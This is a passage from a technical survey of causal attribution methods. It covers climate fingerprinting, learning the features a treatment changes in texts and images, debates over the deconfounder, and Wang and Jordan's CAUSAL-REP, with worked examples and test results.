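| Part of the temperature record | PNS |
|---|---|
| Global average only | 0.9781 |
| Pattern across regions and decades only | 0.9994 |
| Both | 0.9999 |

The pattern includes differences between land and ocean, differences between hemispheres or latitudes, and nonlinear changes over time. It provides stronger evidence than the global average does.

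The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put the probability that humans were the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century at 95% or more. Hannart and Naveau compare their 0.9999 with that figure, but the two probabilities are for different claims, because human influence could be necessary and sufficient for a distinctive pattern without accounting for most of the warming.

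Hannart and Naveau offer two explanations for the gap. First, the IPCC's experts may have allowed for additional uncertainty, although Σ would have to be 2.4 times larger to bring PNS down to 0.95, which they consider too much to be the whole explanation. Second, earlier studies summarised the record along the directions in which the climate naturally varies most, where noise can hide the signal. When they did the same with ten such directions, PNS fell from 0.9994 to 0.92 for the pattern and from 0.9999 to 0.992 overall.

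The result depends much more on Σ than on monotonicity, without which PNS would still lie between 0.9999 and 1. Hannart and Naveau warn that stronger correlations in the noise could greatly reduce the probability, because natural variability would then look more like a coherent response to human influence. Ten simulated centuries from one climate model provide little data for estimating those correlations, let alone for distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

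### Is it legitimate to maximise the evidence?

Choosing an event because it makes causation look likely resembles choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. Hannart and Naveau defend the choice by comparing the event to a fingerprint. They argue that someone who asks what caused a record, without naming any feature of it, is implicitly asking about the features that best reveal the cause. An ideal fingerprint, with a PNS of 1, would always appear with human influence and never without it.

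The procedure also limits researchers' ability to exploit chance features of the observed record. The simulations determine which differences the index measures, and the observed record affects the index only through the estimated sizes of two kinds of error. The record can still weaken the case for human influence, because the threshold must lie below the observed value. If the observed trend in the bell-curve example had been 0 instead of 4, the highest possible PNS would have been 0.50. If it had been −1, the highest possible PNS would have been 0.16.

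This defence works for an open question about the whole record, but not when the question already specifies the event. For example, a strong fingerprint in global temperatures would not answer a farmer's question about the heatwave that destroyed their crop.

The choice of index can matter a lot for extreme rainfall. In *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory*, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019) point out that very heavy rain is rare even with human influence and can still occur without it, so PNS stays near zero at every threshold. They instead choose the weight of each location in a regional average to maximise PN. In simulations of European winters from 1985 to 2014, these weights gave higher values of PN than equal weights did, especially for rainfall heavy enough to occur about once in fifty years. But if human influence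 has changed rainfall at only one of two places, the weights that maximise PN may ignore the other, and the result then gives no information about flooding there. Kiriliouk and Naveau also caution that the patterns they found may be specific to the one climate model they used.

### Why a simulator makes this possible

Nobody has observed the twentieth century without human emissions. The record of our one Earth contains no untreated cases, so positivity fails completely, and adjusting for common causes could not fix this. Researchers can instead use a climate model to run the century again with human influence switched off. Because they set the cause themselves, nothing confounds it, and they do not have to learn the missing distribution from biased records. However, errors in the simulator become errors in the answer.

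To attribute a change to carbon dioxide, researchers also need simulations of a world with every influence except carbon dioxide, but the standard sets of climate simulations that Hannart and Naveau used did not include one. Researchers could subtract the simulated effect of carbon dioxide from the effect of all influences together, but this assumes that the effects add up. That assumption works well for large-scale temperatures but appears to fail for rainfall.

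### Finding what a treatment changes in a text or image

A hospital that introduces an AI tool for drafting clinical notes has no simulator of how its doctors would have written without it. It does have notes written with and without the tool. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, show how to learn from such data which feature of the notes the tool changes most. (Image generators can sometimes play the simulator's part, but they have to learn it from data.)

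An average effect requires subtraction, and nobody can subtract one note from another. Wibisono and Wang first convert each note into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network, and then apply a score g that runs from 0 to 1. The score might measure formality or length. Its average effect is

θ(g) = E[g(Y_x)] − E[g(Y_x')]

where Y_x is the note a doctor would write with the tool and Y_x' the note without it. The "maximally contrasting feature" is the score with the largest θ(g) in a chosen class, such as all the scores that a neural network of a given design can compute.

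Doctors decide when to use the tool, so the comparison may be confounded. Suppose they use it for 80% of routine visits and 20% of complex ones. A simple comparison would then mostly contrast routine notes with complex notes. Wibisono and Wang correct for this with the propensity score e(C), the probability of using the tool given the visit's recorded characteristics, C. With A = 1 if the doctor used the tool and A = 0 otherwise,

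θ(g) = E[A·g(Y)/e(C) − (1 − A)·g(Y)/(1 − e(C))]

Each note's weight is one divided by the probability of the treatment it received. A note written with the tool counts five times if the visit was complex and 1.25 times if it was routine, which restores the balance between the two kinds of visit. The formula requires positivity, no interference between visits, and a record of everything that affects both tool use and the notes.

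Researchers could instead predict the score from C separately for each group, but the score changes during training, so they would have to keep refitting the predictions. Wibisono and Wang tried two such methods and found them unstable. The propensity score does not depend on g, so they estimate it once, on half the data, and use the other half to learn the feature.

If the class is unrestricted, the best score is 1 for every kind of note that the tool makes more common and 0 for every kind it makes less common, so it defines an event, as Hannart and Naveau's index and threshold do. If the numbers describing the notes are normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups, the two methods give the same direction, Σ⁻¹(μ − μ').

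That formula can give weight to something the treatment does not change. If the tool makes notes more formal but no more polite, and the two traits are correlated, politeness still enters the score because it helps separate the groups. Researchers therefore cannot treat each ingredient of the score as a separate effect. Wibisono and Wang call their method a search rather than confirmatory inference. A researcher reads notes with high and low scores, decides what distinguishes them, and can then test that feature in a follow-up study. New data are important for that test because a flexible enough score could separate any two small sets of notes even if the tool did nothing.

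### Tests on formality and blur

Wibisono and Wang tested the method on data in which they controlled the treatment's effect. For text, they used sentences from online discussions about entertainment or family, each labeled formal or informal. Topic was a confounder because it affected both the chance of treatment and the chance that a sentence was formal. In the first version, treatment made sentences more formal in both topics. They did not give the method the formality labels, but its score averaged about 0.2 for informal sentences and 0.86 for formal ones.

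In the second version, treatment made entertainment sentences less formal and family sentences more formal. Wibisono and Wang let the score depend on topic. Informal sentences then scored higher on entertainment (0.68 against 0.10) and formal ones scored higher on family (0.72 against 0.23), as they should.

The image experiment used synthetic pictures of up to 40 cells. Treatment made the pictures blurrier, and the number of cells affected both treatment and blur. A neural network separated the number of cells from the rest of each picture's appearance, and the method searched only the rest. New pictures with scores below 0.2 had an average blur of 10.0, and those with scores above 0.8 had an average of 34.6. The design implies averages of about 10 without treatment and 34 with it.

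These tests were favourable because each had only one confounder, which the researchers had created and recorded. Real clinical notes would depend on the doctor, the patient and the time available, and some of these might go unrecorded.

### An average effect, not a probability of causation

The maximally contrasting feature has the largest average effect, but an average effect is not a probability of causation. In the first formality test, treatment raised the share of formal sentences from about 40% to 75%, an average effect of 35 points. As with the headache drug, these shares only bound the probabilities of causation. PNS for formality could lie between 0.35 and 0.60, and PN for a formal sentence written under treatment could lie between 0.46 and 0.80.

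Hannart and Naveau interpret the same kind of difference as PNS because they assume monotonicity. That assumption barely affects the answer when the effect is 0.9999, but at 0.35 the answer would depend on it. Monotonicity is also harder to defend for writing, since a tool that makes most notes more formal may make a few doctors' notes less formal.

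## Identification when the cause is an image or a text, 2019 to 2021

When annotators label photographs, the cause is a whole image and the effect is a yes-or-no label. This reverses the clinical notes example, in which a simple cause, the AI tool, had a complicated effect. Suppose annotators correctly label each of 1,000 photographs by whether it shows a dog.

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
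| Dog | 475 | 25 |
| No dog | 25 | 475 |

Of the 500 photographs with grass, 475 (95%) have the label "dog", compared with 25 (5%) of the 500 without grass. Grass has no effect on the label despite this raw difference of 0.90. With or without grass, the label rate is 100% among photographs with a dog and 0% among those without one, so the difference due to grass is 0 in both groups. Holding grass fixed in the same way gives the dog an effect of 1.

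Only the 50 photographs in the two small cells show that grass has no effect on the label. Without them, every dog stands on grass and every lawn has a dog, so the label rate for dogs without grass is zero divided by zero. This is a positivity violation. An annotator who looked for dogs and one who looked for grass would label the remaining 950 photographs identically, so the effect of the grass and the effect of the dog could each be anything from 0 to 1. More photographs of the same two kinds would not narrow either range.

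Positivity can also nearly fail. If the annotators made a mistake on one photograph in ten, the adjusted difference for grass would have a standard error of about 0.04 with 25 photographs in each small cell and about 0.21 with one in each.

To build the table, someone must already have chosen dogs and grass as the relevant features and recorded both. Raw images contain only pixels, and hidden circumstances may have made some of those pixels occur together. Statisticians who study many causes at once were already debating whether such hidden circumstances can be recovered from the causes themselves.

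### Recovering a hidden confounder from many causes

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, take the example of a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because certain actors work in action films, which also tend to earn more. Even if nobody recorded the genre, it can be partly inferred from the casts, since actors who work in the same genre often appear together.

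Their method, the "deconfounder", uses this trace in three steps. The researcher first fits a factor model to the casts. In this model, each film has a hidden variable, and the appearances of different actors are independent of one another once its value is known. The researcher then estimates each film's hidden variable from its cast, and finally adjusts for the estimate as if it were a recorded confounder.

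The method can work only if no hidden confounder affects just one cause, because such a confounder would leave no pattern across the cast. Wang and Blei considered this weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounders. They also pointed out that researchers can check how well a factor model fits the casts, but not whether a list of confounders is complete.

A journal published the paper in 2019 with several critical comments. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives the fullest version of the central objection, which is that problems arise whether the cast reveals the genre perfectly or imperfectly.

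Suppose 30% of all films are action films, and the producer is considering one particular cast. Half of the films with this cast are action films, and half are hits, but nobody knows whether the hits are the action films or the others. Giving every film this cast would make 30% of films hits if the hits are the action films, and 70% if they are the others. The data are consistent with any figure from 30% to 70%.

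Now suppose these actors appear only in action films, so the genre can be inferred exactly from the cast, and 80% of their films are hits. The data then contain no romances with this cast, so there is no evidence about how one would do. If every film had this cast, action hits would make up 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, of all films, and hits in other genres could make up anything from 0 to 70%. The total share of hits could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 94%.

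D'Amour proved that the problem is general. Even if the factor model is unique, the effect of setting all the causes is identified only if there is no confounding or the researcher assumes a particular mathematical form for the outcome. Adding causes does not help, because it only moves the problem from the imperfect case towards the perfect one. In a linear example, some effects that fitted the data had the wrong sign and others were nearly twice the true size, and the range stayed as wide, relative to the true effects, as the number of causes grew.

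D'Amour also fitted a model to 15,000 simulated data points, using a weak penalty of the kind researchers routinely add to stabilise estimates. The penalty determined where in the range the estimate fell. Its influence almost disappeared after D'Amour added two proxies, which are variables that the confounder affects but that have no causal connection to the causes or the outcome.

Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, reached the same conclusion from the adjustment formula. The estimated confounder is a function of the cast, so each cast occurs with only one value of it, but the formula requires that cast's revenue at every other value too. Wang and Blei had avoided this problem in one theorem by assuming that the cast and the confounder contribute separately to revenue, and that the estimated confounder stays constant over ranges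 of the causes. Imai and Jiang thought these restrictions might severely limit the method's use. They also noted that casting Sean Connery as James Bond may influence who plays M. Such influence makes the actors' appearances dependent even without a confounder. Replying to another group of critics in a paper also called *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei advise against using the method when the causes affect one another.

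In one counterexample from *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020), two causes are independent, and the proposed substitute for the confounder is a coin flip unrelated to anything else. The causes are still independent given the flip, as the factor model requires, but adjusting for it cannot remove confounding.

In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) answered that the substitute must be "pinpointed", meaning that the causes determine its value exactly. The counterexample fails this condition because no function of the two causes can predict a coin flip. Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the clarified assumptions were enough to control for confounding, but said that these assumptions created new problems for the original theorems. Wang and Blei acknowledged that a pinpointed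 confounder violates positivity for the full set of causes, and that their theorems therefore need further assumptions.

Some causal effects can still be identified. D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) traces the difficulty to using the same causes both to measure the confounder and as the treatments. The remedy is to use some causes to measure the confounder and study the effects of others. If the supporting cast reveals a film's genre, and every genre includes films with and without a particular lead actor, then that actor's effect is identified. The effect of replacing one cast with another is also identified if both casts imply the same genre. *Multiple Causes* (2019) applies a related idea to diet, where unrecorded lifestyle affects both what people eat and their body fat. Some foods serve as proxies for lifestyle so that researchers can study the effects of others. Similarly, most of the pixels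 in an image could reveal the kind of scene, while a few others serve as the cause.

### Why more pixels make positivity harder

A researcher could avoid hidden variables by adjusting directly for the rest of the picture, but this is demanding, as *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows. To find the effect of grass, the researcher would have to compare photographs that are alike in every pixel outside the lawn.

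Strict overlap is a stronger form of positivity on which many modern estimators rely. It requires every unit's probability of treatment to lie between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. Suppose η is 0.1 and half of all units receive the treatment. Then a unit's recorded characteristics, however many there are, can together change its odds of treatment by a factor of at most nine. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 picture raised the odds of grass by 1%, together they would raise them by a factor of about 2,400.

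Strict overlap therefore requires the treated and untreated groups to look more alike as the number of characteristics, p, grows. If the characteristics are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the two groups' means can be at most 2.67/√p when η is 0.1. This limit hardly matters for a single characteristic, but for 784 pixels it is 0.095 standard deviations. Strict overlap also means that no classifier could guess with more than 90% accuracy whether there is grass by looking at the rest of the picture, although a person could probably do much better from the sky and the trees.

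*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the result as a tension between two assumptions. Adjusting for more variables usually makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but it also makes treatment more predictable.

Researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping units whose probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1. In the 1,000 photographs, the probability of grass is 95% with a dog and 5% without one. Trimming to the range from 10% to 90% would discard every photograph.

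D'Amour and colleagues also describe conditions that make strict overlap easier to satisfy. Their limit on the average gap need not tighten when a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, as they may in images. If treatment depends on the characteristics only through one hidden variable, overlap at each value of that variable is enough. For example, if grass depends on the rest of the picture only through the kind of place shown, it is enough that each kind of place sometimes has grass and sometimes doesn't. Wang and Jordan base their analysis of images on such a hidden variable.

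### What it means to switch on the grass

Whether an image shows grass is a function of its pixels, and many different arrangements of pixels show grass. The effect of adding grass to an image is therefore undefined until someone specifies which arrangement to use. A drug doesn't have this problem, because a doctor can give it without first deciding anything else about the patient.

In *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021) encountered this problem in genetics. Ancestry confounds the relation between genes and disease, and geneticists estimate ancestry from the same genome whose effects they want to know. A given genome always yields the same estimated ancestry, so positivity fails for the genome as a whole, just as it did for the film casts. Puli and colleagues therefore ask about the effects of functions of the treatment. For a course of medication,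 for example, one could ask about the effect of the total dose instead of each individual dose.

Their functional intervention sets a function of the treatment to a chosen value by drawing the whole treatment at random, at a given level of the confounder, from the treatments for which the function takes that value. The corresponding condition, functional positivity, requires every value of the function to occur at every level of the confounder. It does not require the full treatment to vary freely.

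Wang and Jordan apply this to images. X is the whole image, X₁ to X_m are its pixels, f(X) is a feature and Y is the label. In their causal graph, a hidden common cause C, the "design" of the image, affects all the pixels and accounts for all the correlation between them. The pixels in turn affect the label. There is no arrow from C to the label, and nothing else affects both the image and the label, because annotators see only the image. The same graph can describe a text, with X_j as the number of times word j occurs and C as, say, the topic.

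The feature is not a separate variable in the graph, since it cannot change unless the pixels do. Wang and Jordan define its effect by a functional intervention:

P(y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫∫ P(y | X) · P(X | C, f(X) = z) · P(C) dX dC

Here "do" marks a value that someone imposes, so P(y | do(x)) is another way to write P(y_x). The formula describes sampling a value of C from the population, sampling an image with that value and the required feature, and showing the image to an annotator.

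To apply it to the 1,000 photographs, suppose half come from parks and half from living rooms, and let C be the place. Dogs appear in 97.4% of the park photographs and 2.6% of the living-room photographs. Grass, which may be visible through a living-room window, appears at the same rates, and within each place it appears independently of dogs. These rates reproduce the table.

Imposing grass means choosing one of the two places with equal probability, then drawing a photograph taken there that shows grass. The photograph contains a dog 97.4% of the time in a park and 2.6% of the time in a living room, so half of the labels will be "dog". Imposing no grass also makes half of the labels "dog", because within each place the dog does not depend on the grass, so the effect of grass is 0. Imposing a dog makes every label "dog" and imposing no dog makes none of them so, which means the effect of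 the dog is 1.

The answer depends on the choice of C. If all the photographs came from a single pool, with no C held fixed, a photograph with grass would usually also show a dog, and the effect of grass would be 0.90 again. The procedure works in the example because the place accounts for the whole correlation between dogs and grass.

A functional intervention also differs from editing one photograph, because it replaces the photograph with a new one from the same kind of place, in which everything else may differ. Suppose someone independently samples one park photograph with grass and another without it. In about 2.5% of such pairs, the first will contain a dog and the second will not, even though annotators ignore grass. Someone who asks whether this particular photograph would still be labeled "dog" without its lawn probably has a smaller change in mind.

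### A lower bound, and labels for images that never occur

Wang and Jordan score a feature by its PNS. They extend Tian and Pearl's lower bound for a yes-or-no cause to features with any number of values:

PNS ≥ P(y | do(f(X) = z)) − P(y | do(f(X) ≠ z))

The second term averages over the feature's other values in proportion to how often they occur. The bound is again exact under monotonicity. For the dog it equals 1, so PNS must be 1. For the grass it equals 0, which leaves PNS undetermined. Both rates are one half, as in Pearl's coin bet, and on their own they allow a PNS as high as 0.5. Applying the bounds separately to parks and living rooms lowers the upper bound to 0.026. Wang and Jordan use only the lower bound, since a high upper bound is no evidence that PNS is high. That makes sense for finding causes, but a low score does not by itself rule out a feature as a cause.

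Computing the bound requires the two interventional probabilities. These depend on the definition of a functional intervention, which includes P(y | X), the label rate for every possible image. Wang and Jordan argue that P(y | X) cannot be determined from any collection of photographs. Most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur in a photograph. Those that do occur form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and on this surface at least one pixel is an exact function of the others, x_j = g(other pixels).

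Take any rule that predicts the label correctly and add this term to it:

α · (x_j − g(other pixels))

Suppose two pixels have the same brightness in every image in the collection, and annotators report that brightness. The rule "report x₁" fits the data, and "report x₁ + α(x₁ − x₂)" fits exactly as well for any α, because x₁ − x₂ is zero for every image in the collection. With α = −1, the second rule becomes "report x₂", which relies entirely on the other pixel. For an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second rule predicts 1 + α, which can be any number depending on α.

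The 950 photographs left after emptying the small cells have the same defect. If dog and grass are each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, dog − grass is always zero. A neural network trained on these photographs may therefore learn to detect grass instead of dogs, and make no errors until it is tested on a photograph such as one of a dog on a carpet. Wang and Jordan give this as one reason why networks that learn directly from images can pick up spurious features and then fail on new data.

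### Three conditions and a formula

They conclude that researchers should not try to identify the effect of a feature that depends on every pixel. They consider only features computed from a subset S of the pixels and impose three conditions.

- **Pinpointability:** the image determines C exactly, so C = h(X) for some function h. The researcher must know h, apart from a relabeling of its values.
- **Positivity:** any values of the pixels in S that occur at all must also occur at every value of C.
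- **Observability:** every combination of values of the pixels in S must be possible. Two pixels that always match cannot both be in S.

Pinpointability comes from Wang and Blei, who needed the hidden variable because it confounded the causes and the outcome. But in Wang and Jordan's graph, nothing confounds the image and the label, and C matters only because the definition of a functional intervention holds it fixed.

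Under these conditions, the effect of the feature is

P(y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(y | f(X) = z, h(X)) · P(h(X)) dh(X)

This is ordinary adjustment with C as the confounder, and the full image no longer appears. Knowing C would not change how annotators label an image they can see, so averaging P(y | X) over images with a given C and a given feature gives the label rate in that group, which is available in the data.

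Putting the formula into the lower bound gives Wang and Jordan's theorem. For a collection of n images, in which image i has pixels x_i and label y_i, the score of a feature is at least

∏ᵢ ∫ [P(y_i | f(X) = f(x_i), C) − P(y_i | f(X) ≠ f(x_i), C)] · P(C) dC

The score is the product of one factor per image. In the park and living-room example, every factor is 1 for the dog and 0 for the grass, so the dog scores 1 and the grass scores 0. The product is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if no factor is negative, because two negative factors have a positive product. Replacing negative factors with zero, as Tian and Pearl's bound does, avoids this problem.

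A second version of the theorem gives a score for one feature while holding the others fixed. For example, if a representation contains both "dog's face" and "four legs", and every dog in the collection has four legs, this score shows whether the legs add anything once the face is known. Wang and Jordan later search for the features that maximise this score.

These conditions are stricter than the formula needs. A functional intervention draws only images that could occur, so it never uses the annotators' response to static. The formula needs only that C can be pinpointed and that the feature itself varies at every value of C, a requirement Puli and colleagues call functional positivity. The stricter conditions are still useful in a search because they cover every feature someone might compute from the chosen pixels.

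But even the weaker condition fails when two features always occur together. Suppose one set of pixels shows the dog and a separate set shows the grass. In Wang and Jordan's graph, the two sets must be independent once C is known. Two features that always match can be independent only if neither varies, so C must determine both. No photograph drawn with C fixed can then show a dog without grass. Neither feature therefore has an identifiable score, and Wang and Jordan's method excludes both.

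### Can the image reveal C while the feature still varies?

Pinpointability is easiest to satisfy when many pixels carry information about C, but positivity gets harder to satisfy as the feature carries more of that information. A simple model shows how quickly the two conditions conflict.

Suppose C is either "lawn" or "no lawn", each with probability one half. Given C, each pixel is green independently of the others, with probability 90% if there is a lawn and 10% if there is not. An image has the feature "looks grassy" if most pixels in some chosen set are green.

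| Pixels in the feature | Chance of "looks grassy" when there is no lawn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 25 | about 1 in 6 million |

The second column is also the probability of guessing C wrong from the same pixels. The better the pixels reveal the scene, the rarer the exceptions needed to separate the feature from the scene. With 25 pixels, positivity holds in theory, but a researcher would have to look through about six million pictures without a lawn to find one that looks grassy.

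The solution is to divide the pixels into two groups, as D'Amour did with the film casts. In a picture of 784 pixels, 779 can reveal C while the other five define the feature. About four of 500 pictures without a lawn would then look grassy, so the feature would be rare among them but still possible. Wang and Jordan therefore expect positivity to hold most often for features that depend on a few pixels far apart. In a text, the feature might be the presence of a few words, each of which would have to appear in some texts and not in others, whatever the topic. "Delicious" might meet this condition in a collection of restaurant and hotel reviews, but "battery" probably would not if the collection also included phone reviews.

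In Wang and Jordan's graph, the pixels are independent once C is known. Independent pixels will practically never form a dog's face by chance, so C must already determine whether the picture contains a dog. The feature then hardly varies once C is fixed, and its effect cannot be estimated. The park and living-room example avoided this problem because C was only the place, and a picture of either place could be with or without a dog. But the pixels that make up a dog would then be correlated within each place, which the graph does not allow. Taken literally, the theorem works best for features such as five scattered pixels, which nobody would name, and worst for the dog in Wang and Jordan's running example.

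The pixels don't guarantee that a fitted model will find the C a researcher might want, one that describes the scene but leaves out the dog. Wang and Jordan recommend fitting a factor model to the images and checking that each image leaves little uncertainty about its C. In an example with five highly correlated pixels, they accept a variance below 0.01, a threshold they call subjective. A model with more hidden dimensions usually fits the images better but makes C harder to pinpoint. Low uncertainty within one model is also limited evidence that its implied effect is right, because some of D'Amour's examples have different factor models that fit the same data equally well but imply different effects.

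### When the label comes from the world

Because the annotators see only the image, neither C nor anything else confounds the image and the label. Many outcomes of interest don't come from people who see only the image. Suppose an animal shelter posts a photograph of each dog online and records whether someone adopts the dog within a week. The manager wants to know whether grass in the photograph makes adoption more likely.

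Half of the dogs are friendly. The staff photograph 80% of the friendly dogs outdoors on grass, but only 20% of the shy ones. Visitors who meet the dogs adopt 70% of the friendly ones and 30% of the shy ones, regardless of the background in the photograph. The adoption rate is then 62% for dogs photographed on grass and 38% for the others. If friendly and shy dogs look the same in photographs, temperament cannot be computed from the image. Adjusting for anything computed from the photographs would leave the difference at 24 points, and the manager would wrongly conclude that photographing dogs on grass increases adoptions.

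If temperament does show in the photograph, for example in the dog's posture, C can include it and the adjustment formula still gives the right answer, because the label rate at each value of C already accounts for any effect of C on the outcome. Puli and colleagues studied this situation, in which the confounder is a function of the treatment. The adjustment requires some friendly dogs indoors and some shy dogs on grass, which the shelter has. It also requires that nothing outside the photograph affects both the picture and the adoption, which the photographs cannot confirm. If the manager instead showed strangers only the photographs and asked which dogs they would adopt, there would be no such confounding, but the result would describe the strangers' answers and not actual adoptions.

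Written reviews can have the same problem. A customer's opinion shapes both the words of the review and the star rating, so the rating is not a response to the words. A rating of the review by a reader who doesn't know the customer would fit Wang and Jordan's graph better.

Whether an image feature causes a label depends on how the label was produced. A shadow on a chest X-ray may cause a radiologist to write "pneumonia", and removing the shadow from the image would change the report. If the label comes from a later laboratory test, the infection caused both the shadow and the test result. The shadow may then predict the result very well, but its probability of causation is zero, because editing the image would not change the result.

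## Learning features by maximising the probability of causation, 2021 to 2026

Wang and Jordan's theorem gives a lower bound on PNS for a feature that someone has already chosen. Their algorithm, CAUSAL-REP, uses this bound to search for features, so people don't have to propose ones like "dog's face" or "grass" first. It learns a representation, a short list of numbers computed from each image or text, by adjusting the computation to raise the bound.

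### From a bound to a training objective

The search starts by estimating C, the hidden common cause of the pixels. Wang and Jordan fit a factor model to the unlabelled images and check that it estimates each image's C with little uncertainty. If it does, they treat the best estimate of C as if they had observed it.

They then choose a family of possible representations. For images, this might be every function that a neural network of a given size can compute, and for text, every weighted average of word counts. For each candidate representation f, they fit a second model that predicts the label from the features and C. Its predictions supply the lower bound on each feature's conditional PNS, which is the feature's score with the other features held fixed. The algorithm looks for the f that maximises

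Σ_j log(lower bound for feature j) + λ · penalty(f)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Any change to f also changes how the features relate to the label, so the algorithm has to keep refitting the label model. After training, Wang and Jordan discard C and fit a new predictor that uses only the features.

They use conditional scores to keep out near-copies, which add nothing once the original feature is known.

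The penalty has two parts:

penalty(f) = average of log(1 − R_j²) − α · ‖W‖²

R_j² is the share of feature j's variation that C explains, and this part is meant to encourage positivity. The logarithm is −0.7 if C explains half of the variation, −4.6 if it explains 99%, and minus infinity if it explains everything. When a real feature and a spurious one always occur together, C determines both, so the penalty rules out both. For example, the algorithm learns neither "dog" nor "grass" from photographs in which every dog stands on a lawn. However, the check can miss violations of positivity. If C is symmetric around zero and the regression used to compute R² is linear, a feature equal to C² has an R² of zero even though C determines it completely.

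‖W‖², the sum of the squared weights in f, is meant to support observability, which requires that the pixels behind a feature can take any combination of values. Wang and Jordan expect a large α to leave each feature dependent on only a few pixels. But the penalty can also favour spreading weight across pixels that always match, which violates observability. If two pixels always match, a weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the sum, while a weight of 0.5 on each adds only 0.5.

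### What the linear version rewards

If the label is a number and the label model is linear, Wang and Jordan's bound simplifies to

log(lower bound for feature j) ≈ n · β_j² / 2σ² + constant

where n is the number of images, β_j is the regression coefficient of feature j, and σ² is the variance that the model leaves unexplained. They scale every feature to a standard deviation of 1. Maximising the bound then means looking for features with large coefficients after adjusting for C and for the other features.

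This formula is better understood as a way to rank features than as the logarithm of a probability. The derivation twice replaces eˣ with 1 + x, which is accurate only when x is close to zero. The two replacements can't both be accurate, because the first requires each image's contribution to the bound to be near 0 and the second requires it to be near 1.

Even the formula's ranking can mislead, because it can place two features that are almost copies of each other above a more distinct pair, which the conditional score was supposed to prevent. Suppose the label equals a property u of the image plus noise, while another property s is unrelated to u, C or the label, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With u and s as the two features, the coefficients are 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 1. If u is replaced with s + 0.1u, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the new pair carries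 exactly the same information. But its coefficients are about 10 and −10, and their squares add up to about 200, so the formula ranks it higher. The R² penalty does not help, because it compares each feature with C and not with the other features.

### Simulated features

Wang and Jordan first tested the scores on two yes-or-no features. Z1 is present in 40% of cases, and Z2 copies Z1 with an error rate that they varied. One label, Y1, copies Z1 with a 20% error rate. Z2 is therefore spurious for Y1, as its conditional score correctly showed.

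The unconditional score did not rule out Z2, and it rose as the two features became more correlated. If Z2 matches Z1 90% of the time, the unconditional lower bound is 0.47 for Z2, not far below the 0.60 for Z1. The conditional score can rule out Z2 only because Z1 is also on the list of features.

The example also shows how far the lower bound can be below PNS. If the errors in Y1 would occur regardless of Z1's value, then Z1 produces the label in 80% of cases and prevents it in the other 20%. PNS is then 0.8, while the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Monotonicity fails because of the ordinary labelling errors the simulation adds.

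The second test used five numerical variables, of which only two affected the outcome. Their correlations were above 0.8 in the training data and about 0.2 in the test data. CAUSAL-REP predicted the test outcomes better than linear regression, and nearly as well as a regression that used only the two relevant variables. CAUSAL-REP's advantage here is that it needs fewer examples. With enough data, ordinary regression would also have found the right coefficients, because the true relation was linear and the data contained all five variables.

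### Coloured digits and faces

Colored MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with colour added as a spurious feature. Wang and Jordan used the digits 3 and 8, made colour strongly correlated with the digit in training, and reversed the correlation in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no method could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. If 90% of the training digits have the expected colour, a predictor that uses only colour scores 70% in training and 30% in the test.

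To estimate C, they used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, here 64, and then reconstructs the image from them. CAUSAL-REP stayed close to 75% however strongly colour and digit were correlated in training. An ordinary network and a predictor based directly on the VAE's numbers got worse as the correlation increased. Changing the number of values in the VAE's list made little difference to CAUSAL-REP.

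The colours depended on the digit drawn, apparently before the label errors were added, so colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known. As in the five-variable test, using the spurious feature would not improve the predictions of an ordinary method with unlimited data.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, is harder. Wang and Jordan selected 5,000 training and 5,000 test images so that a target attribute and a spurious one were strongly correlated only in the training images. The last three columns show accuracy on the test images.

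| Target | Spurious attribute | Correlation in training | Correlation in test | CAUSAL-REP | Ordinary network | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 0.78 | −0.80 | 53.9% | 51.4% | 49.9% |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 0.80 | −0.79 | 52.1% | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.79 | −0.79 | 53.7% | 50.5% | 48.5% |
| Black hair | Open mouth | 0.79 | −0.80 | 59.4% | 56.6% | 50.5% |
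| Moustache | Black hair | 0.76 | −0.78 | 52.5% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Goatee | Male | 0.89 | 0.05 | 72.8% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Moustache | Male | 0.89 | 0.09 | 78.7% | 55.5% | 85.5% |

CAUSAL-REP beat the ordinary network on every pair, but in the five pairs whose correlation reversed, its lead was only one to three points, and the reported spreads for the two methods were about two to six points. Random guessing would score about 50% on a balanced attribute, so most of these results show that CAUSAL-REP avoided relying fully on the spurious attribute, but not that it learned to recognise the target.

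The much higher scores in the last two rows come from an easier test, in which the correlation disappeared instead of reversing. Positivity also fails there, because only men in the selected images have a goatee or moustache. The VAE, which doesn't use the probability of causation, did best on both pairs.

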